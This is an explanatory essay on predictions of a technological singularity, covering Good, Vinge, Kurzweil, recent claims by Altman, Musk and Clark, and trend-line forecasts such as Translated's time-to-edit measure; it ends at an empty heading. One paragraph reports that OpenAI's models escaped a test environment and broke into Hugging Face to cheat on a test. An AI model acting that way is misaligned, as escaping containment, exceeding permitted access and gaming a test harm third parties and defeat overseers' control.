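# Predictions of a singularity within ten years, and the claim that generative AI is its prelude

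## What "singularity" means and what a dated prediction claims

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence makes technological change too fast for people to predict or control. In the usual account, AI systems take over building more capable AI systems, and each generation arrives sooner than the one before. Some technologists and forecasters expect this within about ten years, and a few think it has already begun. Many of them regard generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, as its early stage. Other researchers expect it decades later or doubt that current technology will lead to it. They disagree partly about the technology and partly because they use the word "singularity" for different events.

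Generative AI means models that produce text, computer code, images or actions. Most of the systems discussed here grew out of large language models. To build one, a developer trains a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing. After each round of predictions, a program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragments more likely. After training on trillions of fragments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, which allows it to answer questions and write programs. Developers then train it further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Agents are models that work in a loop, sometimes for hours, issuing a command to a computer,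 reading the result and issuing the next command. Arguments about a singularity rely mostly on agents because AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and reading the results, and an agent can at least attempt all of these tasks.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a finite value, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero. The earliest known use of the word for human history is attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, based on one sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He paraphrases the conversation without dating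 it, and places it straight after von Neumann's worry that civilization might stop valuing abstract science. He doesn't mention thinking machines or give a year for the singularity.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. His definition implies that the machine designs better than any engineer, but it doesn't establish how much harder each further improvement will be to find.

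Good also thought the step from a human-level machine to an ultraintelligent one was small. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine with the intelligence of a man, since people can make human brains more easily by the usual method. Good answered that if anyone could build such a machine, one at double the cost would probably be ultraintelligent, though he offered no calculation. His guesses about the hardware have aged unevenly. He expected vast artificial neural circuitry that would learn by reinforcement and handle ordinary language with ease, but he also suggested connecting the artificial neurons with tiny radio transmitters.

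Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined von Neumann's term with Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that technology would soon create intelligence greater than human, which would then create still greater intelligence on ever shorter time scales. He listed four routes: AI programs, computer networks that "wake up", intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. By "the Singularity" he meant the point where "our models must be discarded". He considered superhuman intelligence its essence, and noted that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge's definition therefore includes the claim that people cannot foresee what follows, because the beings who shape it will surpass us roughly as we surpass other animals.

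The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the same word for a largely different idea. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book on the subject, described the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In his version, people keep up with machines by merging with them, and the resulting thinking is mostly nonbiological. Kurzweil holds that the rate of technological change doubles every decade, but says that growth rates remain finite, with "no discontinuity, no rupture" in the mathematics. The curve is so steep that it only looks like a break to people without enhancements. He compares the Singularity to a black hole's event horizon, the boundary past which an outside observer cannot see. But in an interview about *The Singularity Is Near*, he adds that we can still have "meaningful insights"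 into what lies beyond, much as physicists reason about black holes without having been inside one.

By the time the philosopher David Chalmers's *The Singularity* restated Good's argument, people often called the intelligence explosion itself "the singularity", the same name they used for the result it was supposed to produce.

### Why the senses conflict

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were conflating these ideas. He distinguished three schools of thought and described a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

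The Accelerating Change school, whose main advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential, which can be used to predict fairly precisely when new inventions, including AI, will arrive.

Yudkowsky associates the Event Horizon view of the singularity with Vinge. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind from anything in the past. In its strong form, it also claims that nobody can predict that future at all. Similarly, you would have to play chess at the level of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it would move.

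The Intelligence Explosion is the view held by Good and by Yudkowsky himself. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop behaves like nuclear fission gone critical, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggers k others on average, the total number of improvements, including the first, is 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1. The total is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9, and then the chain dies out. When k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit unless something outside the loop, such as the laws of physics, stops it. AI could therefore multiply the pace of AI research several times over without causing an explosion, if k stays below 1.

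Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims contradict one another. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the Event Horizon claim because it predicts what superhuman minds will do. It also contradicts the Intelligence Explosion claim, under which progress should outpace Moore's law once machines do the designing, because it would run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. The Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion claims also conflict with each other, because saying that capability will surge until it meets physical limits is a prediction about what happens after superhuman AI arrives.

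If capability C grows in proportion to itself, dC/dt = aC, it grows exponentially, doubling at fixed intervals and remaining finite on every date. If the feedback is stronger, say dC/dt = aC², the solution is C = 1/(a(t* − t)), which passes every finite value before a definite date t*. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and Kurzweil's curve doesn't have one. Real machines cannot become infinitely capable, so the equation must fail at some point before t*, and it can't be used to predict what happens then. An exponential also has no special point where growth takes off. Kurzweil writes of a "knee" where the trend becomes noticeable, but the knee moves when the scale of the vertical axis changes. People who agree on the curve can therefore disagree about whether the singularity lies ahead or is already under way, as Sam Altman of OpenAI now says.

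Vinge only partly fits the school that Yudkowsky assigns to him. He based his expectation largely on the steady trend in computer hardware, and he speculated about the post-human era by analogy with how people treat animals. Relying on the hardware trend involves no contradiction, because one can extrapolate a trend up to the singularity and decline to extrapolate it any further. A dated prediction of a singularity in Vinge's sense has to work this way.

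### Four milestones

Most forecasters date a milestone that should come before the singularity, rather than the singularity itself. Four milestones recur in the forecasts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Automated AI research, or recursive self-improvement, is AI systems building more capable successors. It is "partial" while the work still needs people and "full" when it no longer does. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best people in nearly every intellectual field. The singularity comes last, when the resulting change exceeds people's ability to predict or control it.

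This order is customary, but not all of it is logically necessary. AI research is a small part of cognitive work, so machines might automate it before they can match people at everything else, and AGI would then come second.

A date for AGI does not fix the dates of superintelligence or the singularity, because those also depend on the gaps between the three. Good's remark about doubling the cost implies almost no gap between AGI and superintelligence. Vinge expected the human era to end "shortly after" technology could create superhuman intelligence. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil predicts that AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, with superintelligence during the 2030s and the singularity by 2045. Someone who shares Kurzweil's date for AGI and Good's view of the gap would expect superintelligence, and perhaps the singularity, years before Kurzweil does.

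Forecasters can also define the same milestone differently. According to a lawyer's commentary on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, Kurzweil counts a system as AGI only when it equals the top human experts in every field, a standard that no single person has ever met. A forecaster who compares AI with the average person could predict an earlier year for AGI even if they and Kurzweil expected the same progress in AI.

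### Reading a forecast

A forecaster's median is the year by which they give the event a 50% chance, not the year in which they expect it to happen. It also omits how likely they think the event is by other dates. Two people can share a median of 2035 for AGI while one gives it a 5% chance by 2028 and the other 30%. That difference matters more than the shared median to anyone deciding what to prepare for in the next two years.

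The median of a group's predictions is the middle one, and it doesn't show how widely the predictions vary. Five people who name 2028, 2030, 2035, 2060 and 2100 have a median of 2035, and so do five people who all name 2035.

A conditional forecast assumes that some condition holds, and a reader who ignores the condition can mistake a doubter for an optimist. Suppose someone gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving this century. If asked for the median arrival year assuming it does arrive this century, they should name the year by which they think AGI has a 20% chance of having arrived, since 20% is half of 40%. That year could be 2050, even if their unconditional median is after 2100, or doesn't exist because the probability never reaches 50%.

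A forecast can be proved wrong only if people can tell whether the event has happened. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the last thirty years, so Vinge gave fixed dates: he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He also said that if the Singularity failed to happen, hardware performance would level off because engineers could not automate the complexity of design, and nothing would ever "wake up". Kurzweil's Singularity is harder to check because it is partly a matter of how a smooth curve looks to unenhanced people. A median date alone is also hard to prove wrong. If AGI arrives in 2040, a forecaster whose median was 2032 was not necessarily wrong, because they gave even odds to AGI arriving later or never, whereas one who gave a 95% chance by 2032 was wrong or very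 unlucky.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a median of 2032 and thinks that, once AGI exists, there is a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion within five years. The forecaster's median for the singularity is not necessarily 2037, the result of adding five years to 2032.

But both events have to happen. AGI by the end of 2032 has a 50% chance, and an explosion within five years of AGI has a 50% chance if AGI arrives, which gives 25%. The chance of AGI between 2033 and 2037 adds a little more. How much depends on the rest of the distribution, which the two numbers do not specify, so some assumptions are necessary. Suppose the forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in those five years, a 20% chance of arriving later and a 10% chance of never arriving. Suppose also that an explosion is equally likely in each of the first five years after AGI, and that if it has not happened by then,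 it happens much later or never.

| AGI arrives | Chance | Chance of an explosion by the end of 2037, given that arrival | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2032 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2033 to 2037 | 20% | 25% on average | 5% |
| After 2037 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Never | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 30% |

So the forecaster who seemed to be predicting 2037 gives an explosion by that year a 30% chance. AGI has a 90% chance of ever arriving, and an explosion follows promptly in half of those cases, so the chance of a prompt explosion never rises above 45%. Because that is less than half, the median date for an explosion is "never" if slower explosions don't happen.

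The forecaster may instead think that if AGI comes early, the next steps will also come easily. With a 70% chance of a prompt explosion if AGI arrives by 2032 and 25% if it arrives later, the overall figure is still 50%, but the chance of an explosion by 2037 rises to 37.5%. Adding the medians would be correct if the two waiting times were independent and each were symmetric about its median. For someone writing at the end of 2026, symmetry would mean being certain that AGI will arrive by the end of 2038 and that an explosion will follow within ten years, and few people who give a median of 2032 are that certain.

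Even then, 2037 would be a date for an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. To forecast a singularity, the forecaster must also estimate how likely an explosion is to put events beyond human prediction and control, and how likely that is to happen without an explosion, through something like Kurzweil's gradual merger.

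## The view that the singularity has already begun

Several of the people who build and sell AI think the singularity has already started. Some mean that AI now helps to develop AI, others mean that science or business has sped up, and a few have not explained what they mean.

### What the speakers mean

Altman wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He added that robots were not yet walking the streets and that people still died of disease. He described the singularity as happening "bit by bit", with each new capability amazing people until they get used to it and soon expect it. He thinks living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable", which puts him closer to Kurzweil's steep but unbroken curve than to Vinge's point where our models fail.

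Altman thinks the singularity is under way because of feedback loops in AI development. Researchers use AI tools to find new ideas and build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", while conceding that it isn't the same as an AI system updating its own code with complete autonomy. He described two more loops. The economic value of AI pays for more infrastructure to run it, and robots might eventually build other robots, along with chip factories and data centers. The robot loop did not exist when he wrote, though he thought it wasn't far off.

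Thirteen months later, Altman was less careful, saying "We're now, like, in the singularity" on the podcast *Relentless*, in an episode released on 25 July 2026. He said he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment over lunch "in a very not-serious way". ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), took him to mean that AI can now improve itself, but he doesn't specify that in the remarks it quotes.

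Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now competes with it, had posted "We are in the Singularity" three days earlier. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he was replying to a post about recent AI advances. Musk has made the claim since January, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. In a later post he wrote, as a loose justification, that AI is "already superhuman at many things". That is a low standard, since pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for half a century.

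People often count Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the believers, but he made a different claim. On 20 May 2026 he said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity", and he called the current progress in agents a dress rehearsal, according to Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*. Someone in the foothills has not started up the mountain. Other executives avoid the word. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "the AI exponential", Axios reports. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, yet he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*

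In a letter to investors dated 19 August, the leaders of the payments company Stripe (2026) wrote that they had "decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) broke the story, and a spokesperson confirmed to Payments Dive that the letter was authentic. Stripe's leaders admitted that the term was fuzzy and perhaps overworked. They meant that they had seen a large inflection in long-run trends and had chosen to take it seriously. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, a transcript from the spring, chief executive Patrick Collison had already told his guests that it was day 120 of the singularity.

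The only such trend they named was a huge increase in the rate at which people start companies. Stripe also reported that its net revenue in the first half of 2026 was 41% higher than a year earlier. Atlas, its service for setting up a company, now handles over a quarter of all incorporations in Delaware, where many American startups register. OpenRouter, which Stripe was buying, passes customers' requests on to AI models. Its traffic had grown by 9% a week since the start of the year, or roughly seventeenfold over the 33 weeks to the date of the letter.

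These are impressive numbers, but they don't show a break on 1 January. Stripe had already reported that payment volume rose 34% in 2025. The news site ChainCatcher, reporting on the company's data, wrote that Atlas registrations grew 41% that year and that Stripe saw 2025 as the start of the turn. Registrations can also rise because founders choose Atlas over its competitors. Stripe's leaders attribute some of their customers' fast growth to selection, because innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe. And a real jump in new firms would be evidence that AI makes companies easier to start, which it could do without improving itself. Gizmodo's *What If This Was How You Found Out The Singularity Has Begun?* adds that the people making these declarations have a financial stake in them. That is a reason to give their declarations less weight, though it doesn't count against any data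 they produce.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026 that the singularity was here. His newsletter issue *Import AI 480* gives the clearest definition of the term, as the period when science and technology advance faster than "we humans can parse out and make sense of". Under this definition, a singularity can begin before AI is able to build its own successors unaided, which Clark doesn't think it can do yet. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 458* that people "might soon be able" to build a system capable of that. By October he thought full recursive self-improvement was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, his earlier guess.

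### The case for a beginning without a threshold

Smooth growth has no natural starting point. Historians date the beginning of the Industrial Revolution to eighteenth-century Britain, but nobody there could have named the day it began, and most people's lives went on much as before. If AI capability follows a steep, continuous curve, people living through the singularity should expect to see what they see now, with a new model every few months that astonishes people for a week before they complain about its mistakes. The lack of a dramatic break is therefore no evidence that the singularity hasn't begun.

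The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in comments to Business Insider, compared the situation to falling into a black hole. In the remarks that The Week quotes, a person who glides over the event horizon is cut off from the rest of the universe forever, yet "everything still seems the same as before". The comparison supports Altman on one point, since it suggests that ordinary life could continue after the crossing. It also exposes a tension in Altman's essay, which uses the images of an event horizon and "one smooth curve", because an event horizon is a definite boundary with no way back, even if nobody notices it, and a smooth curve has no boundary to cross.

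The argument needs evidence that this curve differs from the ordinary growth of technology, and the most obvious candidate is AI's part in its own development. Clark told the IMF that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. The increase shows that AI has taken over a substantial part of the work of making AI, though more code doesn't necessarily mean faster research. Altman reasons that if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month, the rate of progress would obviously be quite different.

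Clark also cited evidence from science, listing AI contributions to proposed solutions of old mathematical problems and rising scores on hard exams. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from many disciplines, the best system went from 8% in January 2025 to 67.7% in October 2026. His most striking example was TheoPhysEval, a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. The physicist Suvrat Raju wrote that he knew of nobody who could solve a significant fraction of them without AI. The initial percentage score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was in the high eighties, but the model kept flagging some of the official answers as wrong. The physicists checked, repeatedly found subtle errors in their own calculations, and corrected them, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

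This is strong evidence of capability but weaker evidence for a singularity in Clark's sense, because the physicists understood Astra's objections once they looked. Clark gives a better example alongside his definition. A startup called Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to find a proof of a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. People can now be confident that the theorem is true before anyone understands why. If such results accumulate faster than mathematicians can understand them, Clark's condition holds, at least in mathematics.

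### What the critics dispute

Much of the disagreement is about whether rapid progress toward a singularity means that it has begun. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told Business Insider in a comment that Shivam collects, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." He is right if the singularity means Good's intelligence explosion, because AI could make research several times faster without setting one off.

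Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, went further and doubted that Altman believed his own claim. He pointed out that a month earlier Altman had expected AI to be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. That forecast is hard to reconcile with the view that the self-improvement loop has already closed. But it is consistent with Altman's 2025 essay, in which he claimed only that self-improvement was at a larval stage, so Russell's charge depends on holding Altman to a stricter definition than he had used.

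Bostrom doesn't think we have crossed the horizon either. He sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from their work after training ends. He told Business Insider that using one is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Axios notes that people also still perform the essential steps of choosing AI research goals, validating results and overseeing the computing infrastructure. Clark and the Altman of 2025 would accept all of this, but they disagree with Bostrom about how much of the process has to happen before it counts as the singularity.

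In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist Gary Marcus complains that the term has no agreed meaning and that none of the speakers has defined it. He then tries several definitions and argues that none is met. People can still switch technology off, so it has not escaped human control. Humans have not merged with machines, as Kurzweil's version requires. AI does not far surpass every person at every intellectual task, as Good's requires, and Marcus calls the idea that it does "laughable". He considers Hassabis's "foothills" a safer claim. Clark gave a definition in October, which answers the complaint about definitions in his case but not in Musk's. Marcus also cites companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI and are quietly hiring again. This counts against large claims about jobs, but AI research could be speeding up inside a few laboratories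 even while other companies need more staff.

Supporters and critics also drew opposite conclusions from the security incidents of July 2026. Days before Altman's podcast appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. The post that Musk answered mentioned the attack, and the author James Barrat cited it as proof that AI had "slipped from our control". In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, blamed poor network security. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group said in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article that the models were pursuing a task people had given them and that OpenAI could still shut them down. He thinks a real singularity would involve AI setting its own goals, but Good's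 mechanism doesn't require that, since people could ask machines to design better machines. The attack is still poor evidence of an intelligence explosion, because the models broke into a company rather than designing a better machine.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, objects to the reasoning. He told Live Science that the future looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat from any point on an exponential curve, so feeling that we are at a critical point is no evidence that we are. Altman had observed a year earlier that the curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but he used this to explain why the singularity feels gentle.

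Seth's point can be illustrated with a measure of technology that doubles every year. At any date, it is 1,024 times as large as it was ten years earlier, and it will grow by the same factor over the next ten years. Someone looking at that curve in 1996 would have seen the same picture as someone looking at it in 2026, and would have had equally good reason to announce a singularity. A change in the doubling time could distinguish 2026. Stripe claims a change of this kind when it describes an inflection, so Seth's objection doesn't apply to its claim. Altman and Stripe can't both be right about the same quantity, because a smooth exponential doesn't have an inflection on 1 January.

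A smooth curve could still contain a special moment. A reader commenting on an essay by Kevin Kelly pointed out that in a phase transition the rules can change abruptly while the underlying variable moves continuously. In Yudkowsky's comparison with fission, the number of further improvements that each improvement triggers could creep from 0.9 to 1.1 without anybody noticing, and the long-run outcome would be completely different. This would be a real threshold, but to show that we have passed it, someone would have to measure that number rather than the steepness of the curve.

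### Whether the claim can be false

In its weakest form, the gradual view is almost impossible to refute. If "the singularity has begun" means only that AI helps people make better AI and that progress is fast, it is true. But in that sense it was arguably true long ago, because, as Crowcroft remarks, people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint, and programmers have done it with compilers and debuggers. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that on Altman's view each new capability could count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Altman also expects wonders to become routine, so his view doesn't predict much, since it would fit whether people were amazed by new capabilities or bored by them.

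But whether a singularity has begun depends on what happens next. If British industry had stagnated in 1800, nobody would now call the 1780s the start of an industrial revolution. Similarly, if AI speeds up research for a few years and the effect then levels off, 2025 won't have been the start of a singularity. On this reading, the claim that it has begun is partly a forecast that progress will keep accelerating as AI does more of the research, and that partial recursive self-improvement will lead to something much closer to full self-improvement. Seth thinks we could identify a singularity only in hindsight, which fits this reading. If so, nobody can yet justifiably say that one has begun.

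Altman's essay makes some predictions for specific years, but most of them would not show whether the singularity has begun. He wrote that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights, and it did. In July, for example, Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped to produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem in algebra. He deserves credit for that forecast, but someone who expected rapid progress and no singularity could have made the same one. He wrote that 2027 "may" bring robots that do tasks in the real world, which would not be wrong even if no such robots appeared. He also expected one person to get much more done in 2030 than in 2020, which would be a striking change but could come from good software alone.

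Clark's version is easier to test in principle. One could count how many important AI-produced results experts have checked and understood a year later, and see whether the backlog grows. The test would have to cover experts collectively, since for centuries no individual has been able to follow all of science. Clark also described to the IMF a scenario in which American GDP reaches $44 trillion by 2030. It assumes that AI can complete a broad range of tasks autonomously and that businesses adopt it quickly. If GDP falls short, one of those assumptions may have failed, so the shortfall wouldn't show that the singularity hadn't begun. His guess that full recursive self-improvement will become possible in 2027 can be checked much sooner. But his definition could be satisfied even if that guess is wrong, because AI might produce discoveries faster than people can understand them while still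 needing people to build its successors.

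## Dates within a decade drawn from trend lines

Some forecasters reach a date by measuring a quantity, fitting a curve to it and finding the year in which the curve crosses a level they consider decisive. Anyone can check their measurements and redo their arithmetic, which isn't possible when someone on a podcast gives a date without any data.

If a quantity doubles every D years and stands at C today, it reaches a threshold T after D × log₂(T/C) years. An error in T changes the date surprisingly little. If T should have been ten times higher, the date moves back by 3.3 doublings, or a little over three years when D is one year. An error in D is worse, because the whole wait is proportional to D. The formula also assumes that the doubling continues until T and that something important happens there, and most disputes about these forecasts concern one of those assumptions.

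### Computing per dollar

Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that an evolutionary process, whether biological or technological, uses the products of one stage to create the next, so each stage goes faster. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that run on the previous chips. He adds that a technology attracts more money as it becomes more useful, which raises the growth rate itself. The economist Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, calls Moore's law the key to this argument, but Kurzweil traces the trend in computing per dollar back to about 1900. His series runs through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, with the integrated circuit as the fifth technology.

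*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's claim that the 21st century will bring "more like 20,000 years of progress" than 100. The number follows from his assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the rate in 2000 is 1, it is 2 by 2010, 4 by 2020 and 1,024 by 2100. Applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. Applying its starting rate gives half as much. The figure therefore restates the assumption and adds no evidence for it.

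Predicting a date from a trend line requires a threshold as well as a growth rate. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated that imitating the functions of a human brain takes about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020 and software to reach human level by 2029. For the singularity he set a much higher threshold, 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000, which he expected in 2045. If a trillion dollars were spent on computing that year, the machines built would be about a billion times as powerful as all human brains combined.

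Going from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ in 25 years takes 33 doublings, or one every nine months. If computing per dollar doubled every two years, the same increase would take 66 years, until 2086. Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity depends heavily on the growth rate continuing to rise. That date is also nearly two decades away, so he predicts human-level AI within ten years but not a singularity.

His weakest step is from hardware to intelligence, because a computer as powerful as a brain is useless without a program that exploits it. In 2005 he expected brain research, including detailed scans, to supply much of that program's design. Developers have since got far by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, with little knowledge of the brain. This partly vindicates him, since cheap computing mattered more than neuroscience, but it also makes his threshold hard to interpret. Training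 a model and running it take different amounts of computing, and neither amount has to match what a brain uses.

### Goertzel's approaching date

Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who popularized the term AGI, gives dates close to Kurzweil's 2029, though he relies more on judgment than on fitting a curve. In an interview reported in Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020), he expected human-level AGI in five to twenty years and thought it fairly likely that his own company could achieve it in five to seven if it raised enough money. Before a conference in early 2024, he told Koetsier, in *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, that it was three to eight years away, or between 2027 and 2032. Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027* reported that he considered 2029 or 2030 most likely. In January 2026, in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father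 of AGI*, he gave 2027 or 2028 as his best guess.

The near end of Goertzel's range for AGI was 2025 when he spoke in 2020 and is 2027 now, so it has moved two years later in about six years. He therefore doesn't quite deserve the reputation AGI forecasters have for keeping it the same distance away. A forecast of 2027 or 2028 can also be checked soon.

Goertzel expects superintelligence to follow quickly, because an AGI with access to its own code could rewrite it. In 2020 he allowed up to three years for this step. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a debate with the podcaster Shapira, he allowed only months. No trend line can support either figure, since nobody has yet observed an AGI improving itself. The closest evidence is AI's current contribution to AI research, on which other forecasters base their dates. Goertzel shares Kurzweil's date but doubts that scaling up language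 models, the technology now attracting most of the money, will be enough to produce AGI.

### The time it takes to correct a translation

Translated, a company in Rome, drew its date from its own working records. Its *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, which expands on a 2022 talk by chief executive Marco Trombetti, uses a measure called "time to edit". This is the time a professional spends checking and correcting a machine's translation of a segment of text, divided by the number of words in the original. A translator who needs 40 seconds for a 20-word sentence has a time to edit of two seconds per word.

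Translated collected over 2 billion edits made in its translation program, Matecat, by 136,000 freelancers it describes as the best performing in the world. Google's systems produced most of the early machine suggestions, and the company's own ModernMT took over after 2018. For the trend, Translated kept only finished, high-quality work in English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, which machines already handled well. It dropped sentences that took more than ten seconds per word, since the translator had probably been interrupted, and jobs for large customers, where customized systems did far better than average. It also dropped all unedited sentences.

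Translated published the yearly averages as a chart without a table. TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023) gives about 3.5 seconds per word for 2015 and 2 seconds for January 2023. Warner's *The Great Gap* describes the same decline, from well over three seconds in 2014 to around two in 2022. The threshold is one second, roughly the time a professional needs to read a word of a perfect translation and move on.

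From the middle of 2015 to January 2023, the average fell by 1.5 seconds, or about 0.2 seconds a year. It then had 1 second left to fall to reach the threshold. At that rate, this would take five years, so the trend line crosses the threshold in early 2028. The company's head of content told Warner that the date could also be 2027 or 2029.

The projected date depends on the slope. Warner, in *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance*, reports a decline of "a little more than one-tenth of a second per year", which would delay the crossing until the early 2030s. But the same article says the average fell from about 3 seconds in 2017 to just over 2 in 2022, a decline of nearly 0.2 seconds a year, so the smaller figure is probably a mistake.

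A straight line also has to stop somewhere. This one reaches zero in 2033, when translators would be correcting sentences without spending any time on them. Suppose instead that the excess over one second shrinks by a constant proportion each year, as it might if the last errors were the hardest to remove. This curve can pass through the same two points:

| Date | Straight line (seconds per word) | Curve that flattens toward one second |
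|---|---|---|
| Mid-2015 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Spring 2019 | 2.75 | 2.58 |
| January 2023 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| January 2028 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| January 2033 | 0.00 | 1.29 |

The curve comes within a tenth of a second of the threshold only in late 2041. Translated can fairly answer that its data followed the straight line, and its billions of edits should be enough to detect a gap of 0.17 seconds in 2019. That favors the line up to 2022 but doesn't rule out a later bend. Trombetti acknowledged in MultiLingual's *The approaching singularity* that progress might become harder near the goal and take more years.

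The average excludes unedited sentences, so more sentences drop out of the sample as machine translation improves, and a perfect system would leave no data. Because the average covers only the sentences that still needed correction, it could stay above one second even after most of the output was flawless. In this respect, the chart may well understate the progress.

Other problems suggest that time to edit overstates the quality of machine translation. Christopher Kurz, who manages translation at a German wind-turbine maker, told Warner that readers mistake fluent output for correct output. If editors do the same, they will work faster because they miss errors. The company Translated replies that the quality of the finished translations didn't change significantly over the period, which is the right thing to check. Machine translation can also look worse in a whole document than in single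 sentences. After Microsoft researchers claimed human parity for Chinese to English in 2018, a University of Zurich team found that evaluators preferred the machine's version 50% of the time for single sentences but only 37% for entire documents. Translators working in Matecat care about the whole document, so time to edit should capture some of this, but only for the six languages in the sample. Trombetti told TNW that the predicted day may never come for some rare languages.

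### What Translated has claimed since

In November 2024, Translated brought its predicted date forward. *Introducing Lara, a Breakthrough Translation AI System* (2024) announced a model that made fewer errors than the median professional, and predicted that a more powerful version would reach "language singularity" in 2025. The company defined this as the point when top professionals spend as long reviewing the AI's work as they do reviewing their peers' work.

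Translated released Lara 3, the third generation of the model, in July 2026. Its *Introducing Lara 3* (2026) claims first place in blind human evaluations, narrowly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't claim to have reached the language singularity and gives no time-to-edit figure. *The world's most reliable AI translator*, on the company's product site, adds that professionals rated 82% of Lara 3's output as perfect across 21 languages. A competitor's blog post, *The translation singularity* (2026), points out that the 2025 deadline has passed.

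The forecast of 2028 is still open, but the company has made it hard to follow by changing its measure. Translated's *The Power of Languages* reports 2.4 errors per thousand words for the first Lara. In 2022 the company had reported about 50 for machine translation and 5 for text that two professionals had reviewed in turn. Taken at face value, Lara had already beaten the reviewed text, yet the company still placed parity in the future. The texts probably differed in difficulty, and a share of "perfect" sentences can't be converted into seconds per word. Translated's *Time to Edit (TTE)* puts the singularity where time to edit approaches zero, which would require translators to stop reading.

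### From good translation to a singularity

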